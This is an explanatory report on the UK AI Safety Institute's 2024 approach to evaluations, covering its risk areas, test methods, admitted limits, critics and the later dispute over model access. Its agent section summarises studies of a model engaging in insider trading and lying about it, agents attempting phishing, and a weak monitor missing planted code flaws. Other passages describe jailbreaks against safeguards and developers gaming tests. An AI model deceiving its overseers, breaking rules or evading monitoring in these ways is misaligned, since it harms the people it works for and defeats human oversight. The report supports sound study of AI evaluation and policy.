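# The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 approach to evaluations

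## Why did the UK publish an approach to AI testing in February 2024?

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) published a short policy document, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, on 9 February 2024. The document explains how the institute would test advanced AI systems before and after release, which dangers it would look for and how it would choose which systems to test. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, confirmed in a letter to Parliament.

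At the time, the companies that built the most capable AI models did most of the safety testing themselves. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, the government complained that nobody outside those companies could verify the results. It published the 2024 approach to explain how the institute, a public body, would start checking them. No law required developers to take part, and the institute could test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent.

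An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from giving harmful help. An evaluation can be as simple as a list of microbiology questions with known answers. DSIT did not regard evaluations as pass/fail tests or a condition for release.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, used the term mainly for the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The institute mostly used the broader term "advanced AI systems", which also covers models built for a single field, such as biology, if they could do harm there. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards,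 restrict access or delay the release.

### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his technology secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. A month later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each of them agreed to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. In June Sunak announced the deal publicly, describing it as a promise of "early or priority access".

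The government and the companies had not settled what access to the models would involve. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, TIME reported, and officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their tests through a chat interface. There was still a concern that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the testing and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves.

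Two witnesses gave reasons for having AI testers in government in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, pointed to the companies' rush to market and the old problem of firms assessing their own products. He added that the science was so new that it needed public money. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit, argued that private firms cannot test properly for national security risks because they do not know the most extreme cyber and biological threats. He also thought that OpenAI, which had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, would face very large commercial pressure to release its successor early now that it had serious rivals.

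Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, as Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee. Michelle Donelan was the technology secretary, and she published the founding paper on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's researchers became the core of the new body. Its other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed elsewhere in DSIT. The paper gave the institute three functions:

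- to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems
- to carry out foundational research on AI safety
- to exchange information with governments, companies, academics and the public

The institute would not be a regulator, and the government had no plans to legislate soon. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, Donelan ruled out an AI bill for that session of Parliament. She told MPs that the next models would arrive within six months, while a law takes about a year to pass. Testing therefore depended on what the companies had agreed to at Bletchley.

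### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement of what one session on 2 November concluded. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford counted nine companies, presumably counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.) China attended the summit but not this session. Clifford attributed its absence to jurisdiction, saying that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets and that intrusive testing required countries used to working together on security.

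The participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, and "recognised" is a weak verb. The firmest wording on timing is that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", without specifying who has to conduct them.

Governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, but specifically models "developed within their countries", and under their own laws. This was awkward for Britain because the vast majority of the companies were American, as Donelan acknowledged to MPs in December. Read literally, it made most of the models the US government's responsibility first. A further sentence preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed, which gave Britain a basis for involvement but no new power.

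The text gives companies no instructions. It sets no deadline for supplying a model, contains no testing procedure and does not require companies to hand anything over. Its only dated commitment is for the institute to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described something firmer, a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies "will work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models, though the text does not mention such access. He called the agreement "historic" in a UK government press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Some lawyers read it much as he did. Pinsent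 Masons wrote in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that government officials would examine the companies' models.

Six days later Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. But when Dawn Butler MP pressed him on access, he called it "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and conceded that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. He explained that the practical terms belonged in separate access agreements, which the government was still negotiating with three leading companies.

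Sunak had some basis for his account, since the text calls for tests before deployment and the companies allowed their names to appear on it. But he presented a shared view that testing should happen as a promise that it would. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, repeated the stronger version in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report issued on 5 February, writing that companies "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Four days later, the institute returned to weaker wording in the 2024 statement, writing that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing.

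### The week of publication

Ian Hogarth announced in his progress report that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing on models from leading companies. It had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, were joining as research directors.

On 6 February, the government responded to its consultation on AI regulation with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems, but they put off making any until they better understood the risks, which the institute was to study. They also promised to "shortly provide an update" on the institute's approach to evaluations, and that promise is the most direct explanation of the timing.

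Meanwhile, AI companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times story relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). A government spokesperson replied that ministers would expect developers to act on any risks before launch. The institute did little to answer either question in its 2024 statement, giving no timetable and writing that it was not responsible for release decisions.

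Donelan wrote to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the approach on 8 February, the day before its publication. The committee released her letter on 21 February as *Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

The institute's statement reported a team of two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, and partnerships with 22 organisations, all presented as built up since the summit. But Hogarth put the team's frontier AI experience at 150 years in November and 168 in January, so most of the expertise was already there when the taskforce became the institute. The number of partnerships had grown faster, doubling to more than 20 since his previous report.

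### Four areas of risk

The institute planned four kinds of test: automated question sets, probing by experts, studies of how much a model helps people, and trials of AI agents. It would use them in four areas, which Hogarth had already listed on 5 February. Three of these areas (misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems) came from the October 2023 discussion paper. The fourth was safeguards, which are more a defence against harm than a kind of harm.

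DSIT had set out four priorities in the founding paper too, under slightly different names. The table compares the two lists.

| Area in February 2024 | What the institute would examine | DSIT's priorities in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with chemical and biological harm, and with cyber attacks | "Dual-use capabilities": cyber crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation, acquiring weapons |
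| Societal impacts | How AI systems affect the people who interact with them, and which tasks people use them for | Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, effects on democracy and trust, discrimination |
| Autonomous systems | Ability to copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, and create more capable AI models | "Loss of control": deceiving operators, replicating, adapting to human attempts to intervene, creating more powerful systems |
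| Safeguards | How well safety components withstand attempts to get round them | "System safety and security": weak safeguards, insecure model weights, possible remedies |

The institute cut most from the misuse category. Of the five dangers on the November list, it kept the chemical, biological and cyber ones, which it thought could do significant large-scale harm if left unchecked. It asked whether a model would "meaningfully lower barriers" for someone already set on doing damage. It dropped disinformation and moved persuasion to autonomous systems, where the concern is an AI system that manipulates people while acting semi-autonomously online, without needing a propagandist behind it.

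The institute also dropped insecure model weights from safeguards and the ability to adapt to human intervention from autonomous systems. Under societal impacts, it replaced a list of named harms with open questions about use. Clifford told MPs that how far bias counts as a safety matter was one of the big questions the summit had left unanswered. The four areas were priorities rather than strict limits, since the 2024 statement still includes an early study of biased career advice and an example of a fake social media persona that someone could use for disinformation.

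The institute said it chose risks that were "significant and plausible" and that it had the skills to test for, in-house or through a partner. A risk's absence from the list therefore does not necessarily mean that the institute had judged it small. The institute expected to add more risks as it grew.

### Choosing which models to test

The institute did not have the capacity to test every model that companies released, so it planned to start with the systems it judged most likely to have harmful capabilities. It would estimate that likelihood using the computing power used in training ("compute") and how accessible the system was expected to be.

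Compute is a convenient guide because an evaluator can know it before running any tests. Models get predictably better at guessing the next word, their basic training task, as developers add compute and data. But the UK government had warned in the October paper that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. Better prompts and software tools can also raise a model's abilities with little extra compute, so a modestly sized model can be more dangerous than its training compute suggests. For any future legal threshold, DSIT proposed combining compute with scores on capability tests, which it thought worked "reasonably well" together for the time being. The institute called its inputs proxies and intended to develop more rigorous estimates.

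Accessibility means who will be able to use a model, and in what form. The institute would consider both openly released systems and those that companies keep behind access controls. Openly released models were among the most contentious subjects at the summit. Supporters value their transparency and do not want to depend on a few American companies, while opponents object that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it. Clifford had told MPs that, as a rule of thumb, governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. That means a chat window for a chatbot and the whole model for an open release, which testers should be able to train further if users will be able to.

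The institute set no threshold for either input and did not explain how it would weigh the two. A developer could guess from the 2024 statement that a very large, widely available model would attract attention, but could not tell whether its own next release would qualify.

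## How were the four kinds of test meant to work?

The institute planned to begin with automated capability assessments, which the 2024 statement described as "broad but shallow". These put many questions or tasks to a model and leave most of the scoring to software. Human experts would use the results to decide which subjects, and which kinds of input such as text or images, to examine more closely. If a model did unusually well on chemistry questions, for example, chemists would then probe it by hand, which evaluators call red-teaming. Testing in this order saves expert time, but the experts could miss a danger that nobody had written questions about. The institute did not explain where human uplift evaluations and AI agent evaluations would come in the sequence.

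The institute illustrated the techniques with trials from 2023, many of them prepared for the summit at Bletchley Park. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had announced in its second progress report that it would present its first results there in 10-minute demonstrations. These were meant to show a broad audience what the models of the day could do, and the institute cautioned that their purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research". The trials used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are now out of date.

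### Automated capability assessments

An evaluator writes questions with known answers, puts the same set to each model and compares the scores. Writing the set takes a long time, but running it again on a new model is quick. In *Our First Year*, a post marking the institute's first anniversary, Ilott and Leung described automated tests that "fire hundreds of questions at a model" to gauge its abilities quickly. They said that building all the institute's test suites, automated and otherwise, took thousands of hours. Outside help was also expensive. The Find Tender procurement notice *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* lists a £406,100 contract to develop cyber evaluations for the taskforce.

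In the institute's main example, its researchers analysed how models from 2021 to 2023 performed on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. With 101 questions, the later score has a margin of error of about ten points, much smaller than the 55-point rise. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the 5% suggests that the early models had to write their own answers.

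The institute did not publish a human baseline for the 2023 set, meaning the score that people would get on the same questions. Without one, nobody outside the institute can tell whether 60% is a student's level or better than an expert's. The institute later collected baselines for a different set of more than 280 biology questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on that set, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, so a score of 60% on it would be far above expert level.

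The institute also used automated testing to measure a tendency rather than an ability. It generated profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities, and asked a model, playing the part of the teenager's friend, to recommend a career. It then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, to see whether the advice changed. It published figures for one teenager, who was interested in French and history:

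| Career recommended | With affluent parents | With less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

The design is good. Because the interests stay the same, a gap of 80 points must come from the information about the parents, unless the number of runs, which the institute did not give, was tiny. Career advice also has a measurable consequence, since the two jobs pay differently. But results for a single teenager cannot show how biased the model was on average. The institute wrote that it had also found bias by sex but gave no figure, and it did not test whether teenagers would follow the advice.

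For a related trial, the institute repeated Bianchi and colleagues' 2023 study of image generators with newer models, taking the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some models still responded to the prompt "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces.

### Red-teaming

Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teaming lets testers rephrase a request, press for more detail and recognise a plausible answer that would fail in practice. The institute wanted its experts to find out what a model could do and to break the model's safeguards. In the founding paper, DSIT had envisaged work ranging from automated or manual attacks on a whole system to close study of a single safeguard.

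The trial described in the 2024 statement dealt only with safeguards. The institute worked with Faculty AI, a British company, on methods ranging from simple prompts to elaborate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its developer has tried to block. Simple prompts immediately produced help with a dual-use task, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. The more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and the institute judged that people with relatively little skill could use them. In some cases the testers needed no jailbreak because the safeguards did not react to a request for harmful information.

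The institute published these results without explaining the techniques, presumably so that nobody could copy them. It also left out how many models it had tried, how many attempts the testers had made and what share succeeded, though these figures would have been safer to publish than the techniques. It did not explain what the elaborate methods achieved that simple prompts had not.

A successful red-teaming attempt proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The Faculty trial therefore supports the institute's conclusion that people could easily bypass safeguards, at least on the models involved. It is weaker evidence of danger, because a model that complies may still give instructions that are wrong or that a novice cannot follow. The institute acknowledged this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by which time it was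 measuring safeguards by the hours an expert needed to break them.

Expert time is expensive. Contracts Finder (2023), a government register, lists a £487,325 contract with Faculty for AI safety research between 5 September and 3 November 2023, awarded without open competition. The money probably paid for more than the safeguard trial. According to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023), Faculty's job was to identify how far language models could increase a novice bad actor's capability, a question about uplift. The institute's 2024 statement does not attribute any uplift result to Faculty.

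### Human uplift evaluations

A human uplift evaluation compares people who have an AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as web search. In its simplest form:

**uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with existing tools**

Researchers compare people who have access to AI with people who don't, because much dangerous information is already online and a model that merely repeats it adds little to the risk. They cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins. Ilott and Leung mention novices and computer science undergraduates. Ideally, the researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that access to AI is the only systematic difference between them.

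Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 novices attempt a task. Of the 40 with AI, 20 succeed (50%), and of the 40 with web search, 12 succeed (30%). The uplift is 20 percentage points. Another 80 novices would give a somewhat different figure, though, and the standard error estimates how different:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from roughly −1 to 41 points. AI may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people. With 160 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 31 points.

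This problem has occurred in real studies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. The trial lasted eight weeks and took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time. The researchers had planned for about 75 people per group, expecting success rates of around 19% without AI and 40% with it. But 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points.

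So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which is a sign that AI helped along the way. This is a reason to record partial progress as well as final success.

Smaller laboratory studies are demanding too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

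Researchers can save time by setting written tasks instead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A high score on an automated test therefore does not show how much a person would gain from the model. A large gain on written tasks also may not carry over to a laboratory.

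In the institute's 2023 cyber trial, experts at Trail of Bits, a security company, divided a cyber attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a network. They compared the model's performance on each task with that of experts to produce a score. The institute concluded that there might be "a limited number of tasks" in which a model could make a novice more capable or faster.

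But no novices took part in the comparison, with or without AI, so the trial did not measure uplift as the institute defined it. The institute acknowledged in the 2024 statement that the findings rested on the judgement of cyber experts, with no baseline for people working without AI. A model could score well on a task that novices already manage with a search engine, yet provide almost no uplift. It could also score badly on its own and still give novices useful guidance.

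The institute's example has the same weakness. A model produced a highly convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, and the institute thought someone could scale this up to thousands of personas with little effort. This is evidence about the quality of the model's output, but it does not show how much longer a person would have taken without the model, or whether the personas would have fooled anyone.

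The institute compared models with web search in another part of its misuse research. It found that the two often gave people about the same level of information, though models were sometimes faster. Models could sometimes also coach a user or help fix a specific problem, which a search engine cannot do. But they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. These observations are sensible, but the institute published no numbers for this comparison, not even how many people took part, although it had introduced its misuse findings as resting on "quantitative evidence".

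The Institute later commissioned the kind of study its definition calls for. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI to half of 157 participants and not to the other half. Novices with AI gained 18 points on the easiest of three simulated attacks, but most estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

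### AI agent evaluations

An AI agent is a model that can plan, use tools such as a web browser, and act over many steps with little human input. To test one, an evaluator gives it a goal and a working environment and records how far it gets. The institute considered these tests important because a system that can act in the world has more opportunity to do harm.

METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, had published one of the early studies. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. In each agent, a control program sent the model its goal, the model wrote its next action, and the program carried it out and returned the result. This repeated until the agent finished or got stuck. The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a university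 student's login details with a fake email. The agents completed nine of their 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks.

This sort of testing needs close supervision. A person reviewed actions that could affect the outside world, redirected any fraudulent emails and played the student, who had agreed to take part. When a model refused a step, the overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue, because the researchers wanted to know what the agents could do rather than what they were willing to do. The overseer did this ten times in one phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The institute mentioned only "minimal intervention" by an overseer when it described the phishing test.

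In the institute's account, an agent planned the attack, researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. In the run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, the agent researched a different person with the same name, produced a completely unconvincing login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The institute may have been describing another run, since it also showed unpublished METR work at the summit. It concluded that the agents could make and pursue a plan but regularly got stuck and did not do well enough to fool people.

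A failed run shows the limits of one agent. Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that better tools or further training could produce a more capable agent from the same model. Newer models have also far surpassed those results. In 2026 the institute described GPT-5.5 on its publications page as the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks from start to finish.

Apollo Research, another of the institute's partners, studied what an agent does when its goals conflict with the rules. It built a text-based simulation in which a model managed a stock portfolio for a fictional company. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal, then sent it messages from an "employee" warning that the company could go bankrupt. A "colleague" passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had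 known about the merger, it often lied, and it reasoned in its private notes that it was better not to admit to insider trading.

The 70% figure applies to one scenario that the researchers designed to create pressure. The scenario showed that a model could break a rule and hide that it had done so, without anyone telling it to do either. The institute wrote that the demonstration did not support any conclusion about how often a trading agent would behave this way in a real company.

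Redwood Research looked at whether one model could supervise another. A highly capable model wrote code with deliberate security flaws, and a weaker model checked it. The checker missed the flaws about half the time. The institute took this as a sign that supervision may get harder as models improve. That is plausible, but a toy experiment with one strong and one weak model cannot show how the failure rate changes as the gap between them grows.

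## What limits did the institute admit, and what did critics add?

The AI Safety Institute put most of its disclaimers in "A note on evaluations", a short passage in the 2024 statement. It described its tests as preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", because the field had almost no agreed standards for doing them well. It would not designate any system "safe". It gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, and it took no responsibility for their release decisions.

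If the institute tested a new model for help with chemical weapons and found none, the developer could not advertise the model as government-approved, or shift the blame to the institute if the model later gave such help. This caution also had a scientific reason, since failing to find a danger, as with red-teaming, does not prove that there is none.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that by May 2024 the institute was not formally calling systems "unsafe" either. This was probably because of its role rather than the science, since one alarming result can justify the word. The institute was not a regulator, and an official verdict of "unsafe" would have looked like a ruling. It described its work as "a secondary check" that could give governments and companies early warning. Incomplete tests can provide such warnings, as long as nobody takes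 the absence of a warning to mean that a system is safe.

### Confidential methods

The institute kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. In a test of dangerous knowledge, where the developer wants a low score, it could teach the model to refuse those particular questions but leave it able to answer similar ones, which would improve the score without making the model safer. The companies' promise to keep no logs of the testing mattered for the same reason, because the questions passed through their own systems.

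The drawback is that outsiders lose the ordinary ways of checking a result. They cannot repeat the test, judge whether the questions were any good, or see how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. The institute also planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results were worse.

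Some of the institute's secrecy went further than its stated reason required. In May 2024 it published results for five publicly available models but declined to name them, as Computer Weekly reported. Naming them would not have revealed any test questions. Anonymity may have protected the institute's relations with the companies, whose consent it needed, but it also prevented businesses choosing between those models from learning which had weaker safeguards. Earlier that month, the institute had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Outsiders can use it to build their own tests, but it does not help them check results based on questions they cannot see.

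### Too many models for one tester

Shortly before the 2024 statement came out, Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty AI, told The Guardian that the institute had made a "really great start". His company had worked on the institute's safeguard trials. But he worried that the institute would end up "on the hook" for checking a growing number of models, and that a backlog would build up. He wanted it to set standards, including for red-teaming, that other governments and companies could use in their own tests.

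Before the interview appeared, the institute had partly answered Warner by acknowledging that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced. This reduces the number of models to test but does not address his main proposal. A DSIT spokesperson told the newspaper that governments had a key role in testing, but did not respond to the point about a backlog.

There were good reasons not to switch to standards straight away. The institute had just written that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and running tests was the obvious way to learn which standards worked. If companies tested their own models against a government standard, the public would again be relying on firms to assess their own products, the problem the government had created the institute to address. Independent testing firms would avoid this. Faculty was one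 of the firms that could expect to win such work, so Warner had a commercial interest in the idea.

Warner was right about the numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 written answer to Parliament, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, little more than one a month. Westminster Brief records that by May 2026 Narayan was telling the Commons that the government was also developing "a wider AI assurance sector", which is closer to what Warner wanted.

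### From a tested model to a product in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made a more basic criticism in its blog post *Safety first?* (17 May 2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of people in industry, academia and civil society. Its researchers accepted that evaluations help to explore what a model can do, but did not think evaluations could establish whether a model, or a product built on it, was safe for people to use.

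Their main reason was that safety depends on the setting. Someone testing a car engine or a cancer drug knows fairly well how people will use it, and can weigh the benefits against the harms. But a developer can build GPT-4 into a homework helper or a medical app, and testing GPT-4 on its own reveals little about whether either is safe.

The institute had not claimed otherwise, since it refused to call any system safe. But the objection is strong for societal harms. Whether biased career advice hurts a teenager depends on the app, the teenager and what the teenager does next. The institute had partly conceded this in the 2024 statement, where it described plans to base its bias tests more closely on "realistic user behaviours and interaction contexts". The objection is weaker for chemical or cyber misuse, because an attacker may well use the model directly rather than through an app.

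The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features. Its researchers described a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer could give the AI Safety Institute one version to test and sell another. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute planned to test models before and after release, but it did not commit to retesting them after updates or explain how it would confirm that the public was getting the version it had tested.

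This gap matters more for safeguards than for abilities, because a developer can loosen a filter quickly, while a minor update will usually leave a model's extensive virology knowledge intact. But test results about abilities can also go out of date if the developer gives the model new tools.

The researchers pointed out that developers can game evaluations by training a model on the test questions or by choosing tests it does well on. Both are bigger problems when companies test their own models. The institute chose its own tests, and its confidentiality policy guarded against developers training on the questions.

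The researchers had a stronger point about access. Outside testers could usually only send prompts through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model, and could not examine the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this made it very hard to tell whether a model had unforeseen dangerous abilities. This slightly overstates the problem, since good prompting can expose an ability whatever its source. But testers could use the data to decide where to look and to check whether the model had been trained on their questions.

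The researchers wanted to keep evaluations and have the AI Safety Institute work with sector regulators to test products in the settings where people use them. They suggested Red Box, an AI tool that the government was piloting, as a possible case. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's fuller study similarly concluded that evaluations are useful, but only alongside other ways of governing AI.

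### The case for legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that better tests would not be enough, because "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators a right to see models, their training data and their documentation, which Britain could make a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people. It also wanted them to have the power to block releases and remove unsafe products from sale. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that the industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

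Donelan (2024) wrote to a House of Lords committee the day before the blog post appeared, repeating the government's position that the institute was not a regulator. She added that ministers would not legislate without first weighing the risk that new rules might "unduly dampen innovation and competition".

The institute's own disclaimers are another argument against a power to block products. A regulator needs a result it can defend to keep a product off the market, and the institute would not vouch for the accuracy of its feedback. A model that passed would also look officially approved, which the institute was trying to avoid. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the power should come first, because it expected evaluation methods to keep developing in the companies' interests until a public body could demand something better.

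A right of access is easier to defend than a veto, because even an immature test requires access to a model. "Only meaningful" also overstates the case. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reported in 2026 that the institute had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. The institute did this without legal powers, but only because OpenAI had given it access.

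### The dispute over access

By the spring of 2024 it was unclear how many companies were letting the institute test their models before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, cites an April Politico story reporting that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access to a model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. MPs had asked Donelan in the Commons which models the institute would test, and she had not confirmed any.

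The committee was careful to write that the reports would undermine the institute's mission "if true". It asked the government to settle the matter by publishing:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how, and with what findings
- what changes developers had made as a result, and any they had refused to make
- which models the institute had been unable to get, and why

The committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated the demand in a press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, and described Bletchley as an agreement that developers "would submit new models". The Bletchley text was weaker, so a company that refused would have broken the spirit of the summit more clearly than the wording of the text. Naming companies was still a reasonable remedy,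 because no court could enforce the agreement and embarrassment was the main sanction.

A general election followed, and the new Labour government did not reply until January 2025. The committee published the reply as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Ministers declined to publish many of the details, calling them commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. They promised to consult on "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", as quoted in *Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Wiggin.

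They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. Even then, the institute would still have had to ask permission to test.

Two months later, on 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges on AI safety. A company spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and other outside experts, including Apollo Research. But the company said the institute had received the model only after its release.

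Google's reply addressed the suspicion that the institute had never seen the model, but it confirmed the complaint about timing. Tests after release can still lead to repairs, but they come too late to affect the decision to release. Google DeepMind had reportedly given early access in 2024 when its rivals had not, but under a voluntary system, a company that behaves well with one model may not do so with the next.

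Ministers were meanwhile becoming vaguer about compulsory testing. On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would require it. The minister, Feryal Clark, promised AI legislation in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but did not say whether it would include testing. In October, when the government was asked to assess how mandatory testing would affect the risk to the public, Narayan replied that the institute worked with developers voluntarily, but offered no assessment and did not mention a bill.

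The public learned little more about access. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it can access. Nearly two years after the committee's request, ministers still refused to publish a list.

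### International principles before a British bill

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration in favour of human control of AI and mandatory measures before release. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a "power to stop". The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for much the same powers in 2024.

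Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, set out the government's plans before the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and AI as a force for good. He said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would agree to this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were asking for intervention.

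In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office called the intended agreement a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. This role was close to the one Warner had wanted for it. The government also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but did not require them to accept it.

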